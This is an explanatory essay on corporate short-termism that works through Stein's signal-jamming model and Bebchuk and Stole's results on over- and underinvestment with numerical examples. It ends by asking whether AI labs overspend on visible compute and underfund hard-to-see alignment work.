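# How short horizons favour visible investment over hidden investment, and whether this happens at AI labs

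## What outsiders know about a firm's investment

Managerial short-termism, or myopia, means raising a firm's current earnings or share price at the expense of its long-run value. In the familiar version, a manager cuts maintenance, training or research because they cost money this year and pay off later. In the early 1990s, economists showed that the same motive can also lead managers to spend too much on long-run projects. Which mistake to expect depends on what outsiders know. Outsiders are the shareholders, analysts and possible buyers who don't work at the firm but whose opinions set its price.

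Suppose a software company has two projects, a data centre and a reliability programme in which engineers look for faults in the company's products before customers run into them. The company publishes the cost of the data centre and records it in its accounts as a fixed asset. The reliability programme's cost is mostly salaries, which the accounts combine with everyone else's in one large figure for running expenses. An analyst who reads the accounts can tell fairly exactly what the data centre cost, but not whether the company spent ten million dollars or a hundred million on reliability.

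Both projects are investments, since money goes out now and profits come in later. The data centre is a visible investment because outsiders can observe how much the firm spends on it. The reliability programme is a hidden investment, because outsiders either cannot observe the amount or cannot tell it apart from running costs. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, makes much the same distinction. Anyone can identify a new factory, but a company may also put extra staff on client service for a year to win loyalty, or hold its prices down to gain market share, and from outside these look like rising costs or a weakening business. Accountants make some of this investment easier to see, for instance by listing research and development separately, but some long-term investment will always be counted among the ordinary costs that reduce this year's profit.

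Even when an investment is visible, outsiders may have little idea what it will earn. They may know exactly what the data centre cost, but its earnings depend on contracts still under negotiation, how well the engineers run it, and demand that the managers have studied and the shareholders have not. Managers often know an investment's productivity, the amount of long-run value it yields, better than anyone outside the firm.

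### The case where nothing is hidden

We judge whether a manager spends too much or too little by comparison with efficient investment, the amount that maximises the firm's true long-run value. If the first $50 million of reliability work brings in later profits worth $200 million in today's money, the next $50 million brings in $100 million, and a further $50 million brings in only $30 million, then the efficient amount is $100 million. It brings in $300 million, a net gain of $200 million, whereas the third $50 million would lose $20 million.

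In *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, Froot, Perold and Stein describe a project with the same totals, $100 million spent and $300 million returned, which shareholders understand as well as management does. The company's market value rises by $200 million on the day of the announcement. A shareholder who plans to sell next week gains as much per share as one who plans to hold for twenty years. In the reliability example, spending only $50 million would raise the market value by $150 million, and spending $150 million would raise it by $180 million. So a manager who cared only about tomorrow's share price would still choose to spend $100 million.

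Many economists used to dismiss complaints about short-termism. They argued that if investors look ahead and know what managers know, today's share price already reflects the profits expected in the distant future, so raising the price doesn't conflict with raising the firm's long-term value. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on investors knowing what managers know.

### The weight on today's price

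Let w, the price weight, be the share of a manager's payoff that depends on the current price of the firm. It runs from 0 to 1. If P is the current price and V the long-run value, then, leaving dividends aside,

payoff = w × P + (1 − w) × V.

A manager has a short horizon if w is above zero, meaning that she cares about the current price as well as long-run value. If w = 0, she cares only about the long run. Stein writes the weight as pi and interprets it as the fraction of her shares that the manager sells at today's price, while she keeps the rest indefinitely.

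Even a manager who wants to keep all her shares can have a positive w, because a takeover could force her to sell them at the market price. In that case, w is the probability of a takeover. Stein (1988), in *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia*, starts from the worry that temporarily low earnings will leave a company undervalued and therefore vulnerable to a takeover. This worry was realistic at the time. Froot and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of Fortune 500 companies changed hands in the 1980s in deals that began as hostile bids.

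The need to raise money has a similar effect. The lower the share price when a company sells new shares, the larger the fraction of the company its existing owners give up. Cash reserves reduce that need. Between 1982 and 1985, American companies issued new equity worth about 0.8% of GDP a year, compared with about 0.2% in Japan and in Germany. By 1986–88, Germany had caught up and the gap between America and Japan had shrunk by about two thirds. A bonus that depends on this year's share price can have the same effect as the need to raise money.

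If all of a firm's shareholders plan to sell within the week, they will press management for a high share price now. Average holding periods are a poor guide to this pressure, as Froot and colleagues show with an example. In one company, a tenth of the shares change hands five times a year and the rest are never traded. In another, every shareholder sells after two years. Turnover is 50% a year in both, but most of the first company's owners never sell, so its managers can probably be more patient.

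Managers say they attach weight to the share price. Stein cites a survey of about 500 large American and Japanese companies, which James Abegglen and George Stalk discussed in a 1985 book. American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine corporate objectives, while Japanese executives ranked it last. This is decent evidence that w varies between countries, but it does not show that anyone cut a good project. A positive w may even do some good. Managers who ignore the share price may use the freedom to build empires or to live well at the company's expense, and Froot and colleagues accept that pressure to raise the price, over any horizon, can restrain them.

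A positive w does harm when outsiders don't know everything the manager knows. Suppose that, in the reliability programme example, shareholders see only that earnings have dropped by $100 million. They might treat the drop as a loss and mark the company down by the same amount. The manager knows that the programme adds $200 million in the long run. Going ahead changes her payoff by −100w + 200(1 − w), which is 200 − 300w, in millions, so she goes ahead only if w is below two thirds. If shareholders instead take the drop as a sign that the whole business is decaying and mark the company down by $400 million, she goes ahead only if w is below one third. Both reactions are reasonable, because falling earnings often do mean a business is in trouble, and shareholders have no way to tell that this one isn't.

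### Which way the distortion runs

Outsiders may not know how much a firm invests, or how productive that investment is. *Do Short-Term Objectives Lead to Under- or Overinvestment in Long-Term Projects?* (Bebchuk and Stole, 1993) compares the two cases and finds that they distort investment in opposite directions. The table also includes the benchmark in which outsiders know both.

| What outsiders see | Example | Result when w is above zero |
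|---|---|---|
| The amount and the productivity | A data centre with a published cost and a published long-term contract for its whole capacity | Efficient investment |
| The amount, but not the productivity | A data centre with a published cost and uncertain future earnings | Overinvestment |
| Not the amount | A reliability programme inside running expenses | Underinvestment |

A company overinvests in a project when it spends more than the efficient amount on it, and underinvests when it spends less. It can therefore overinvest in a data centre that is small for its industry and underinvest in a large reliability programme.

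One company can also make both mistakes at once, as the software company might by spending too much on its data centre and too little on reliability. Each distortion arises for a project taken by itself, so the table does not show that the data centre takes money from the reliability budget. A company with plenty of money could make both mistakes without moving any of it between the two projects. For spending on one to reduce spending on the other, something else has to link their budgets.

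The division between visible and hidden investment is also a simplification, because investors can know a lot about next year's cash flow and almost nothing about the next decade's. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2023), in *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment*, found that firms with long-term projects invested more when investors' long-term information improved, and that firms with short-term projects invested more when short-term information improved. So outsiders' information matters for a project when it covers the period in which that project pays off.

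### Signalling and signal-jamming

Overinvestment in the data centre is signalling, which means taking an action that others can observe to show them something they cannot observe directly. Underinvestment in the reliability programme is signal-jamming, which means taking a hidden action to improve a figure, such as current earnings, that others use as evidence.

The standard example of signalling is Michael Spence's account of education, which *Signalling* (Rasmusen, 2005) illustrates with numbers. Half of all workers produce output worth 2 and half produce 5.5, but employers cannot tell them apart. Workers can take a course that teaches nothing useful. The effort is equivalent to losing 4 in pay for a less able worker and about 1.45 for an able one. Suppose employers pay 5.5 to those who took the course and 2 to those who did not. An able worker takes it, because that leaves them with about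 4.05 rather than 2. A less able worker would end up with only 1.5, so they don't take it. Employers therefore judge each worker correctly, but every able worker has to put effort into a useless course to avoid being mistaken for a less able one.

The size of a data centre can signal that a project is good, much as the course can signal that a worker is able. A manager with a highly productive project loses less by building more than the efficient amount than a manager with a mediocre one, because each extra hall of machines still earns a decent return. The manager with the better project can therefore build so much that the other manager would not want to copy her. Investors see the size and correctly infer that her project is good, though they also know she has overbuilt. She overbuilds because investors would think her project was worse if she built only the efficient amount.

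There is some evidence that companies communicate with investors through actions like this. Share prices tend to rise when a company announces a higher dividend, even if it announces nothing else. Froot and colleagues point out that a purely financial change like this should not move the price if shareholders already knew what management knew.

Signal-jamming is less intuitive, because it persists even though it deceives nobody. Suppose investors believe that every manager cuts $10 million a year from hidden programmes to make earnings look better, so they subtract $10 million from whatever earnings a company reports. A manager who does cut $10 million gets a fair valuation. A manager who cuts nothing reports $10 million less than if she had made the cut, and investors, who can't see that she held back, still subtract $10 million. Her company then looks weaker than it is, which hurts her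 in proportion to w.

The manager would like to promise not to trim investment, and investors would like to believe her. But if they believed her and stopped correcting for trimming, she could trim in secret and get a higher share price. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. Managers therefore trim even though it doesn't fool the market, and investors are right to expect it.

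The distinction textbooks often draw, that signalling reveals information and jamming conceals it, fits Rasmusen's example of jamming better than it fits the trimming manager. In Rasmusen's example, an established firm that knows how much customers would pay keeps its price low so that a would-be rival cannot find out, and the rival stays partly uninformed. In Stein's version, the manager knows no more than investors do about the underlying health of the business. She hides only the trimming, and investors work that out and correct for it. They end up knowing exactly what they would have known if she had left the programme alone, but the programme is smaller. An overbuilt data centre at least shows investors which projects are good, which may help them direct money to better uses, whereas jamming has no such benefit to offset the harm it does.

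### The question about AI labs

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, may resemble the software company. Their equivalent of the data centre would be compute, the computing capacity used to train, study and run those models. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists growth in compute, better algorithms and better data among the drivers of recent progress. The equivalent of the reliability programme would be alignment work, the research and engineering meant to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Alignment work overlaps with two tasks that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists for researchers: defining a system's purpose and verifying that the system works as specified. If outsiders can see what a lab spends on compute but cannot verify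 its alignment work, does the lab's concern for its current price lead it to overspend on compute and the capabilities that compute makes possible? And does that extra spending take resources away from alignment work, or would alignment work be underfunded anyway because outsiders cannot see it?

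## Why managers cut investment that outsiders cannot see

Suppose the software company has no data centre to build and runs only the reliability programme. No visible project competes for money, so if the manager still spends too little on reliability, it is probably because outsiders cannot see the spending. Stein's 1989 model covers this case and gives a formula for how much hidden work the manager will cut.

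### Borrowing from next year

In the model, a company's natural earnings are what it would earn in a year if the manager did nothing to change the figure. They have two parts:

natural earnings = z + v.

The permanent part, z, equals last year's level plus a lasting random change, up or down. The transitory part, v, is luck that disappears within the year. A group of new customers who will keep buying raises z, while a single large order raises only v. Nobody, including the manager, observes the two parts separately.

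She improves the figure by borrowing b dollars from next year's earnings. No bank is involved: she might postpone a round of fault-finding, or put off hiring support staff. Next year the company earns less by an amount c(b), so that

reported earnings = z + v + b − c(last year's b).

If shareholders require a return of r, the first dollar the manager borrows costs 1 + r dollars next year. Each further dollar costs more, because she gives up the least profitable work first. If r is 10%, she starts with projects that would have returned 10%, which the company can drop without loss, then gives up those that would have returned 15%, 20% or 30%. The company's long-run value is highest when she borrows nothing (b = 0).

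Economists write the cost of the last dollar borrowed as c′(b). If c′(b) is 1.20, the manager has cancelled every hidden project that would have returned less than 20%. Her hurdle rate, the lowest return at which she will approve a project, is then 20%, while the efficient hurdle rate is r.

### What an extra dollar of earnings does to the price

Investors correct the reported figure for the borrowing they expect, which gives them natural earnings. They then forecast the future from a weighted average of this year's natural earnings and those of earlier years. The weight on the current year is α (alpha), and it depends on k, the variance of the lasting shocks divided by the variance of the passing ones:

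α = √(k²/4 + k) − k/2.

If k is 0.05, then α is 0.2, and the weights on earlier years shrink by a fifth with each year further back, to 0.16, 0.128 and so on. A company would have a k of 0.05 if luck typically moved its earnings by $100 million in a year and lasting changes moved them by about $22 million. If lasting changes were much larger than luck, α would be close to 1 and investors would mostly ignore earlier years' earnings.

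With an α of 0.2, one extra dollar of earnings this year leads investors to expect 20 cents more in every future year. Discounted at 10%, those extra earnings are worth $2 today, so the manager can add $2 to the company's market value by moving one dollar of earnings from next year into this one.

Stein took this kind of inference from labour economics. *Promotion Signaling and Signal Jamming* (2026) lists Bengt Holmström's 1982 paper as one of two classics on signal-jamming. In Holmström's model, neither the worker nor her employers know her ability. Employers judge her by her output, which she can raise through effort they cannot see. Her hidden effort produces something, whereas Stein's manager gets a better figure by giving up good projects.

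### The manager's hurdle rate

Stein's company pays out all its earnings as dividends, and the manager collects this year's dividend on all her shares before she sells the fraction w. Borrowing changes nothing beyond next year, so the part of her payoff that matters here is

this year's earnings + w × price + (1 − w) × next year's earnings ÷ (1 + r).

One more borrowed dollar adds 1 to this year's earnings and α/r to the price, and takes c′(b) from next year's earnings. She stops borrowing when the gain equals the loss:

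1 + wα/r = (1 − w) × c′(b) ÷ (1 + r).

Rearranged, this is Stein's result:

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − w)] × [1 + wα/r].

If r = 0.10, w = 0.05 and α = 0.2, the first bracket is 1.10/0.95, or about 1.158, and the second is 1.10. Their product is about 1.274, so the manager demands a return of about 27% from hidden projects instead of 10%. She turns down a project that would return 20%, although it would make the company more valuable. The projects she approves are unusually good, so a rise in the share price when a company announces an investment does not prove that its manager invests enough.

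Her hurdle rate rises partly because she will have sold 5% of her shares before next year's earnings arrive, and the buyers won't pay her for work they cannot see. That alone would raise the rate from 10% to about 16%. It rises further because each extra dollar of earnings adds $2 to the price. The table gives the hurdle rate for other values, with r still at 10%.

| Price weight (w) | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
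|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 11% | 13% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 27% | 74% |
| 0.10 | 22% | 47% | 144% |

The percentages in the example are illustrative. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) compiles what about 3,000 companies told analysts about their hurdle rates and their cost of capital, which is the return that investors require. On average, the hurdle rate was 3 percentage points above the cost of capital, compared with 17 in the example. The gap was larger at firms with little competition, tight financial or organisational constraints, or firm-specific risks, none of which is Stein's mechanism. Still, a manager who cancels training is unlikely to tell analysts what return she would have required from it, so the hurdle rate for hidden work could be higher than the one she reports.

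The formula also leaves out a reason for the manager to borrow less from future earnings. It assumes that each year she plans to sell 5% of her shares now and keep the rest indefinitely, yet she sells again the next year. If she foresaw the next sale, she would worry that the earnings she had borrowed would lower next year's price. The 27% figure depends on her not foreseeing it. Stein acknowledges the inconsistency, suggests that a succession of managers would remove it, and says that the main results don't depend on it.

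### Why the cuts continue when investors expect them

Investors who know r, w, α and the cost of borrowing can work out b as well as the manager can. Suppose the first dollar she borrows costs $1.10, and each extra million dollars raises the cost of the last dollar by one cent. She then borrows about $17.4 million a year, at which point the last dollar costs $1.274. In the first year, earnings rise by the full $17.4 million. From the second year on, she still borrows $17.4 million a year, but the company also bears the cost of the previous year's borrowing, about $20.6 million. It therefore reports $3.2 million a year less than if she had never started. About $1.7 million of that is the ordinary 10% for having the money a year early, and the other $1.5 million is waste. Investors add the $3.2 million back and judge the underlying business correctly.

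She cannot easily stop borrowing. If she borrowed nothing one year, the company would report $17.4 million less than investors expected. They would think the business was weakening and value the shares about $35 million lower, and the dividend would also be smaller. The $20.6 million she had saved would not appear until the following year. Stopping would add about $1.4 million to the company's long-run value, in today's money. But if she owned all the shares and was about to sell 5% of them, she would lose about $1.3 million by stopping.

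As in any prisoner's dilemma, trust would not help. The manager borrows $17.4 million whether investors expect her to borrow that much or nothing, because the last borrowed dollar adds $2 to the market value whatever they believe.

The same trap can arise without any sale of shares. *Should Short-Term Shareholders Have Less Rights?* (Bebchuk and Levit, 2019) describes a manager who fears dismissal. Shareholders judge her ability by the first year's profit minus the inflation they expect, so she inflates the profit to keep her job. Shareholders who plan to sell soon gain nothing from this, because buyers pay less for a company when they expect its manager to do this. Short-term and long-term shareholders therefore want the same rules on how easily the company can replace her. Neither group necessarily wants rules that end the inflation altogether, because a manager who is impossible to remove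 may turn out to be bad.

A company could also try to bring w down to zero by forbidding the manager to sell her shares. *Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008) explains why it might not want to. Owning shares gives her a reason to look after the company's assets, but shares she cannot sell are no use to her in a year when she urgently needs cash. If poor upkeep would be costly enough, the company does better to let her sell early and accept some distortion.

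*The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) challenges Stein's assumption that the manager knows no more about the business than investors do. It considers a company whose share price has fallen, where only the manager knows whether the damage will last. Cutting research does less harm to a basically healthy company than to one in lasting trouble. The healthy company's manager can therefore make the cut, and the higher earnings help investors recognise that her company is sound.

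They tested this on companies whose shares were held by mutual funds caught up in a 2003 trading scandal. Savers withdrew money from the funds, which put downward pressure on the share prices of companies that had nothing to do with the scandal. The more of a company's shares these funds held, the more likely it was to cut research and narrowly meet analysts' profit forecasts. Heavily exposed companies that did so had better share returns over the next three years than comparable firms, so investors may sometimes learn something true from a cut. Even in this model, though, the healthy company invests less than it would if it didn't need to impress investors.

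### A hidden project in round numbers

A single project shows the same trade-off with less algebra. The numbers are an illustration and come from neither Stein nor any company's accounts. The manager spends h on the project now, in millions of dollars, and it brings in 2φ√h later, where φ (phi) is its productivity. Because of the square root, each further million achieves less than the one before. Leaving interest aside, the project's true value is

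V = 2φ√h − h.

Let φ be 10, with all amounts in millions. Spending 25 brings in 100, spending 100 brings in 200, and spending 225 brings in 300. The efficient amount is φ², or 100, where the last million spent brings in about one million. The project is then worth 200 − 100 = 100.

Investors know φ but cannot see h. When the manager spends less, they see a company with more cash and put it down to good business. The price therefore rises by one for each unit she saves. It also includes the later income that investors expect from the project, E, which cannot respond to an amount they don't observe. Her payoff is

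w(E − h) + (1 − w)(2φ√h − h) = wE + (1 − w)2φ√h − h.

She bears the whole cost, h, but counts only a share 1 − w of the income that her spending produces. Her best choice is

h = (1 − w)²φ².

If w is 0.5, she spends 25 instead of 100, and the project's value falls from 100 to 75. Value falls proportionally less than spending because she cancels the least productive work. The loss of value is w²φ², so a small price weight reduces value only slightly. If w is 0.1, she spends 81 and the project is worth 99.

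The next table shows why she and the investors cannot agree on the efficient amount, again with w at 0.5.

| Investors expect her to spend | She spends | Price | True value | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 25 | 175 | 75 | 125 |
| 25 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 25 | 25 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Spending 25 instead of 100 improves the manager's payoff by 25 whether or not investors trust her. Investors know this, so they expect her to spend 25. The price of 75 is correct, but everyone is worse off than in the first row.

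She stops spending when the last million brings in two million, or 1/(1 − w) times what it cost. Stein's formula contains the same factor, but it also accounts for investors projecting one good year into all later ones. The example leaves that out, so it shows a milder version of the problem.

### Factories and start-ups

Stein's theory does not apply to assets that outsiders can easily identify, such as factories. If a manager cancels a factory to save cash, investors can see where the cash came from and have little reason to mistake it for better business. This makes the theory hard to test. Company accounts record plant and equipment most clearly, but managers have the least reason to cut those, so a researcher who relies on the accounts could miss most of the harmful cuts.

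In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, Terry (2023) compared American companies that just reached analysts' profit forecasts with companies that just missed them. In the companies that just reached the forecast, growth was 4.4 percentage points lower for research and development and 3.5 points lower for selling, general and administrative spending. Growth in capital spending was 2 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits Stein's exemption, but accounting rules could produce the same pattern. Companies deduct research from profit at once but spread the cost of a factory over many years, so cancelling a factory would raise this year's profit only slightly, even if nobody noticed. Research spending is also partly visible, although Aghamolla and colleagues point out that companies often fold it into broader categories. Ford, for example, reports most of its engineering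 and research under the cost of sales.

Managers may still cut investment that outsiders can see. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, argue that a manager can gain by underinvesting even when investors see exactly how much the company invests, as long as they don't know how much it should invest.

Stein also expects less pressure on start-ups, because a young company's future may depend on a product that it hasn't yet developed, so investors learn little from its current earnings. A money manager told him of a joke among analysts of high-technology start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Stein was replying to people who cited young biotechnology companies, which lost money, invested heavily and still had high share prices, as proof that the stock market doesn't punish long-term investment. For such companies,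 α in the formula is close to zero. With r at 10% and w at 0.05, the hurdle rate is then about 16% instead of 27%, still above the efficient 10%.

The argument about start-ups goes slightly beyond the model. In the model, α is high when the permanent part of earnings changes quickly, as it might at a young company. Stein has in mind changes that don't show up in current earnings at all, such as progress in a laboratory. Both arguments depend on how strongly investors react to the earnings figure, and Asker and colleagues have some evidence on that. Where share prices did not respond to earnings news, listed companies adjusted their investment to new opportunities as readily as private companies did. Where prices responded more strongly, listed companies adjusted less, but private companies did not.

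A start-up can lose its protection by joining a mature company whose shareholders do watch earnings. Stein describes how Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker, avoided this for a while. From 1980 it bought stakes in small technology firms without having to include their yearly losses in its own income statement. In 1985 a change in accounting standards forced it to include them. Its new investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then recovered to $6.1 million in 1987. Its in-house research, whose accounting had not changed, kept growing, so the new rule is a plausible cause of the fall. But this is only one company, and the stakes may have become less attractive for other reasons.

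Investors who ignore a young company's earnings usually watch another measure, such as sales growth. Until about the end of 1999, analysts valued Amazon almost entirely by its growth, and only later turned to its costs and profits. In Aghion and Stein's model, a manager divides her effort between raising sales and improving profit margins, and investors cannot see the split at the time. If they believe she is pursuing growth, they give more weight to sales, which gives her a reason to keep pursuing growth even once better margins would help the company more. Managers at a company judged by its sales could be as tempted to cut a reliability programme that wins no new customers this year as managers at a mature company judged by its profits.

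## Why managers overspend on projects outsiders can see

The manager of the software company cannot pass off savings from cutting its data centre as better business, because investors would see the cut. But if investors expect managers with good prospects to build more, a larger data centre will make them think better of the company, so she can raise today's share price by spending more.

Before Stein's model, economists had noticed that investors could judge a project by how much a firm puts into it. *The Relationship between the Level of Capital Expenditures and Firm Value* (Trueman, 1986) considers managers who must raise outside money for a project and know more about its future return than investors do. The amount these managers invest can reveal everything they know, and a larger investment indicates a better project. Hayne Leland and David Pyle had argued that insiders show confidence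 in a project by keeping more of its shares. Trueman found that when the size of the investment is also a signal, managers with better projects may hold fewer shares.

Bebchuk and Stole connected this idea to short-termism. They showed that managers with short horizons overinvest when investors can see how much is invested but not how productive the investment is, and a simple example is enough to prove this.

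### The data centre in round numbers

The example is an illustration, and it uses the same formula as the hidden project. All amounts are in millions of dollars. If the company invests I in the data centre, it later receives 2θ√I, where θ (theta) is the data centre's productivity. It is easier to work with x, the square root of the investment. The company then invests x² and receives 2θx, so the data centre's true value is

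V = 2θx − x².

This is highest when x = θ, so the efficient investment is θ². If productivity is 10, the efficient investment is 100, as with the hidden project, and the data centre is then worth 100.

The manager learns θ and then chooses how much to invest. Investors see the amount, form an estimate of θ, written θ̂ (theta-hat), and set the price. The income arrives only later, when it is too late to affect that price. Investors can subtract the cost exactly, because they know it, but they have to estimate the income:

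price = 2θ̂x − x².

The manager's payoff is therefore

w(2θ̂x − x²) + (1 − w)(2θx − x²).

If investors believed that every manager invests efficiently, they would take x as their estimate of θ. With θ at 10 and w at 0.5, a manager who invested 100 would get a price of 100 and a payoff of 100. If she invested 225 instead, x would be 15, so investors would think her productivity was 15 and set a price of 225. The data centre would be worth only 75, but her payoff would be 150, halfway between the price and the true value. She and other managers would therefore overbuild, and investors would find that their belief was wrong.

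### The proof

Investors' beliefs about how firms invest must match what managers choose. The usual candidate for such a match is a separating equilibrium, in which firms of different productivity invest different amounts, so investors can work out each firm's productivity from its spending.

In such an outcome, better firms invest more. Take a better firm with productivity θH, which chooses xH, and a worse one with productivity θL, which chooses xL. Each manager must like her own choice at least as much as the other's, or she would switch. Adding these two conditions together cancels the prices and the costs, and leaves

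2(1 − w)(θH − θL)(xH − xL) ≥ 0.

Since θH is larger than θL, xH is at least as large as xL, and in a separating equilibrium it is strictly larger. So investors are right to raise their estimate of θ when they see a larger investment.

The manager takes this into account. She increases x until a little more would add nothing to her payoff. In equilibrium investors' estimate is correct, so θ̂ = θ at the amount she chooses, and her condition is

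θ + w × x × (dθ̂/dx) = x.

The term dθ̂/dx is how much investors raise their estimate when x goes up by one. The first term on the left is the extra income from building more, and the second is the extra gain in the share price from looking like a better firm. The right-hand side is the extra cost. (All three are halved, which doesn't change the answer.) Because dθ̂/dx is positive, x is larger than θ whenever w is above zero, so the manager invests more than the efficient amount.

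To find out how much more, suppose that productivity can be as low as zero and guess that x is always some multiple b of θ. Investors who know this divide x by b to get their estimate, so dθ̂/dx is 1/b. The condition becomes θ + wθ = bθ, which gives b = 1 + w, and the guess is correct:

x = (1 + w)θ.

If θ is 10 and w is 0.5, x is 15 and the company invests 225 instead of 100. The data centre brings in 300, so the company's net gain is 75 instead of 100. The last dollar the manager spends brings in 67 cents.

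| Price weight (w) | Investment | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 121 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 225 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 361 | 19 |

The loss of value is w²θ², the same as for a hidden project of equal productivity. When w is 0.5, either mistake costs the company 25, although the manager spends 25 on the hidden project and 225 on the data centre.

The square root in the example keeps the numbers simple, but overinvestment doesn't depend on it. Gee, in *Imprecision in Accounting Measurement*, goes through a 2005 model by Kanodia, Singh and Spero that allows for many patterns of cost and income. In that model, investment has to satisfy

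(rise in investment per unit of θ) × (marginal cost − marginal benefit) = (rise in market value per unit of θ).

The marginal benefit here is what one more unit of investment really adds to present and future profit. Better firms invest more, and investors pay more for a firm they think is productive, so the first bracket and the right-hand side are both positive. The marginal cost therefore exceeds the marginal benefit, so the firm has invested too much.

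### Why the manager cannot cut back

Investors can correctly infer θ from the investment of 225. They know that managers with a w of 0.5 choose an x that is 1.5 times the efficient level, so they take the square root of 225, divide by 1.5, and get a θ of 10. They then set a price of 75, which is exactly what the data centre is worth. The next table shows what would happen if the manager chose a different amount while investors kept reasoning this way.

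| She invests | Investors' estimate of θ | Price | True value | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 | 33 | 100 | 67 |
| 144 | 8 | 48 | 96 | 72 |
| 225 | 10 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 324 | 12 | 108 | 36 | 72 |
| 400 | 13.3 | 133 | 0 | 67 |

If she invested the efficient 100, the data centre would be worth more, but investors would mistake her company for a worse one that had overbuilt by the usual amount. The price would fall from 75 to 33. She would gain 25 in true value but lose 42 in price, and because she weights the two equally, she would be worse off. She could say she was being careful with the company's money, but the manager of a company with a θ of 6.7 would have every reason to say the same.

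The manager overbuilds only because investors judge the project's productivity by the size of the building. If they already knew that θ was 10 and ignored the size, both parts of her payoff would be highest at an investment of 100. Reliable information about productivity would therefore stop the overspending. It would not stop underspending on a hidden project, where the manager cuts her spending whatever investors believe, even though they already know the project's productivity.

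Without that information, investors can't agree to ignore the size, because they can use it to identify the better companies. An investor who ignored it would pay too much for weak companies and refuse to pay fair prices for strong ones.

Liang (2019) points out in *How Much Value Does Accounting Imprecision Enhance?* that the current shareholders bear the whole cost of the overinvestment once the price has adjusted. The new shareholders pay 75 for something worth 75. The current shareholders would have liked the manager to promise, before she learned θ, that she would invest efficiently. But once she knows that θ is 10 and investors don't, keeping the promise would lower the price at which some current shareholders are about to sell.

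### The weakest firm

The manager of the firm with the lowest possible productivity invests the efficient amount. Investors already hold the lowest possible estimate of its productivity, so if she were spending more than that amount, she could cut back and make the company more valuable without lowering that estimate. Gee takes this result from a 1979 paper by Riley.

In the example so far, the weakest firm has a θ of zero and invests nothing, so it is easy to overlook. Now suppose everyone knows that no data centre has a θ below 5. A firm with a θ of exactly 5 then invests the efficient 25. The rule x = 1.5θ would have made it invest 56, so that rule no longer holds. The manager's condition is still the same, but its solution now has to start from x = 5 at θ = 5. With w at 0.5, the solution is

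θ = x/1.5 + 41.7/x².

The last term shrinks quickly as x grows, so firms far above the minimum behave almost as they did before.

| Productivity (θ) | Efficient investment | Investment if θ can be as low as 0 | Investment if θ is at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 56 | 25 |
| 6 | 36 | 81 | 64 |
| 8 | 64 | 144 | 133 |
| 10 | 100 | 225 | 216 |

A firm with a θ of 6 spends 64 instead of 36, because it has to build enough that firms with a θ of 5, 5.5 or 5.9 would not want to copy it. The firm with a θ of 10 has many more firms below it to deter, so it invests about 216. Its data centre is worth about 78, only 3 more than when θ could be zero. Keeping the worst projects out of the market would therefore help the firms just above the minimum but do little for the best ones.

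### Income that arrives after the sale

In the model by Kanodia, Singh and Spero, a shareholder owns the firm for one period and then sells it. An investment of k costs k²/2 and brings in θk during that period and a further γθk for the next owner, so γ (gamma) is the ratio of the later income to the earlier income. The manager acts for the current shareholder, who benefits from the later income only to the extent that the buyer pays for it.

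If buyers know both k and θ, the manager invests the efficient amount, (1 + γ)θ. Jiang (2025), in *Module 5*, derives what happens when they see k but not θ. Suppose investors think k is b times θ. They then value the later income at γk × k/b, and the manager chooses k to maximise

θk − k²/2 + γk²/b.

Her best choice is k = θ/(1 − 2γ/b). For investors to be right, this must equal bθ, which gives b = 1 + 2γ. So she invests (1 + 2γ)θ, more than the efficient amount.

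The same model also produces Bebchuk and Stole's other result, underinvestment. If buyers know θ but can measure k only with some error, they work out what the manager will invest from θ alone and treat any other figure in the accounts as measurement error. Nothing she does can then affect the price, so she ignores the later income and invests only θ. With θ at 10 and γ at 1, the efficient k is 20. For the same project, the manager chooses 30 when buyers can see k but not θ, and 10 when they know θ but cannot measure k exactly.

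Dividing the excessive amount by the efficient one gives

(1 + 2γ)/(1 + γ) = 1 + γ/(1 + γ).

The fraction γ/(1 + γ) is the share of the project's income that arrives after the sale. It takes the place of w in the data centre example, where x was 1 + w times the efficient figure. The manager chooses 1.5 times the efficient k when half the income arrives after the sale, and 1.9 times when nine tenths does. This is a reason to expect more overspending on projects that take longer to pay off, even if the owners' plans to sell stay the same.

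Liang fitted this model to American listed companies from 1986 to 2015 and estimated γ at 2.57 for capital spending, such as buildings and equipment, and 5.83 for research and development. If accounts measured investment perfectly, those values would imply a k about 72% above the efficient level for capital spending and 85% above it for research and development. Real accounts are imprecise, which reduces the overspending. The estimates also depend on the assumption that the companies behave as the model describes, so they indicate how large the distortion could be if the theory is right, but don't test the theory.

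### What the result needs

A better firm must gain more than a worse one from each extra unit of investment. In the data centre example, raising investment from 100 to 225 reduces the true value of a firm with a θ of 10 by 25, but reduces that of a firm with a θ of 5 by 75. If the weaker firm invested 225 too, its data centre would be worth −75. Investors would set a price of 75, so with a w of 0.5 its manager's payoff would be zero. She does better by investing 56, which reveals the firm's true productivity and gives her a payoff of about 19.

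Some good news about a company lacks this property. Suppose the manager privately knows that the company is about to win a large lawsuit. The award does not depend on how many machines she installs, so an unnecessary hall would cost her company as much as it would cost a company about to lose its lawsuit. Building one therefore could not show investors which company will win.

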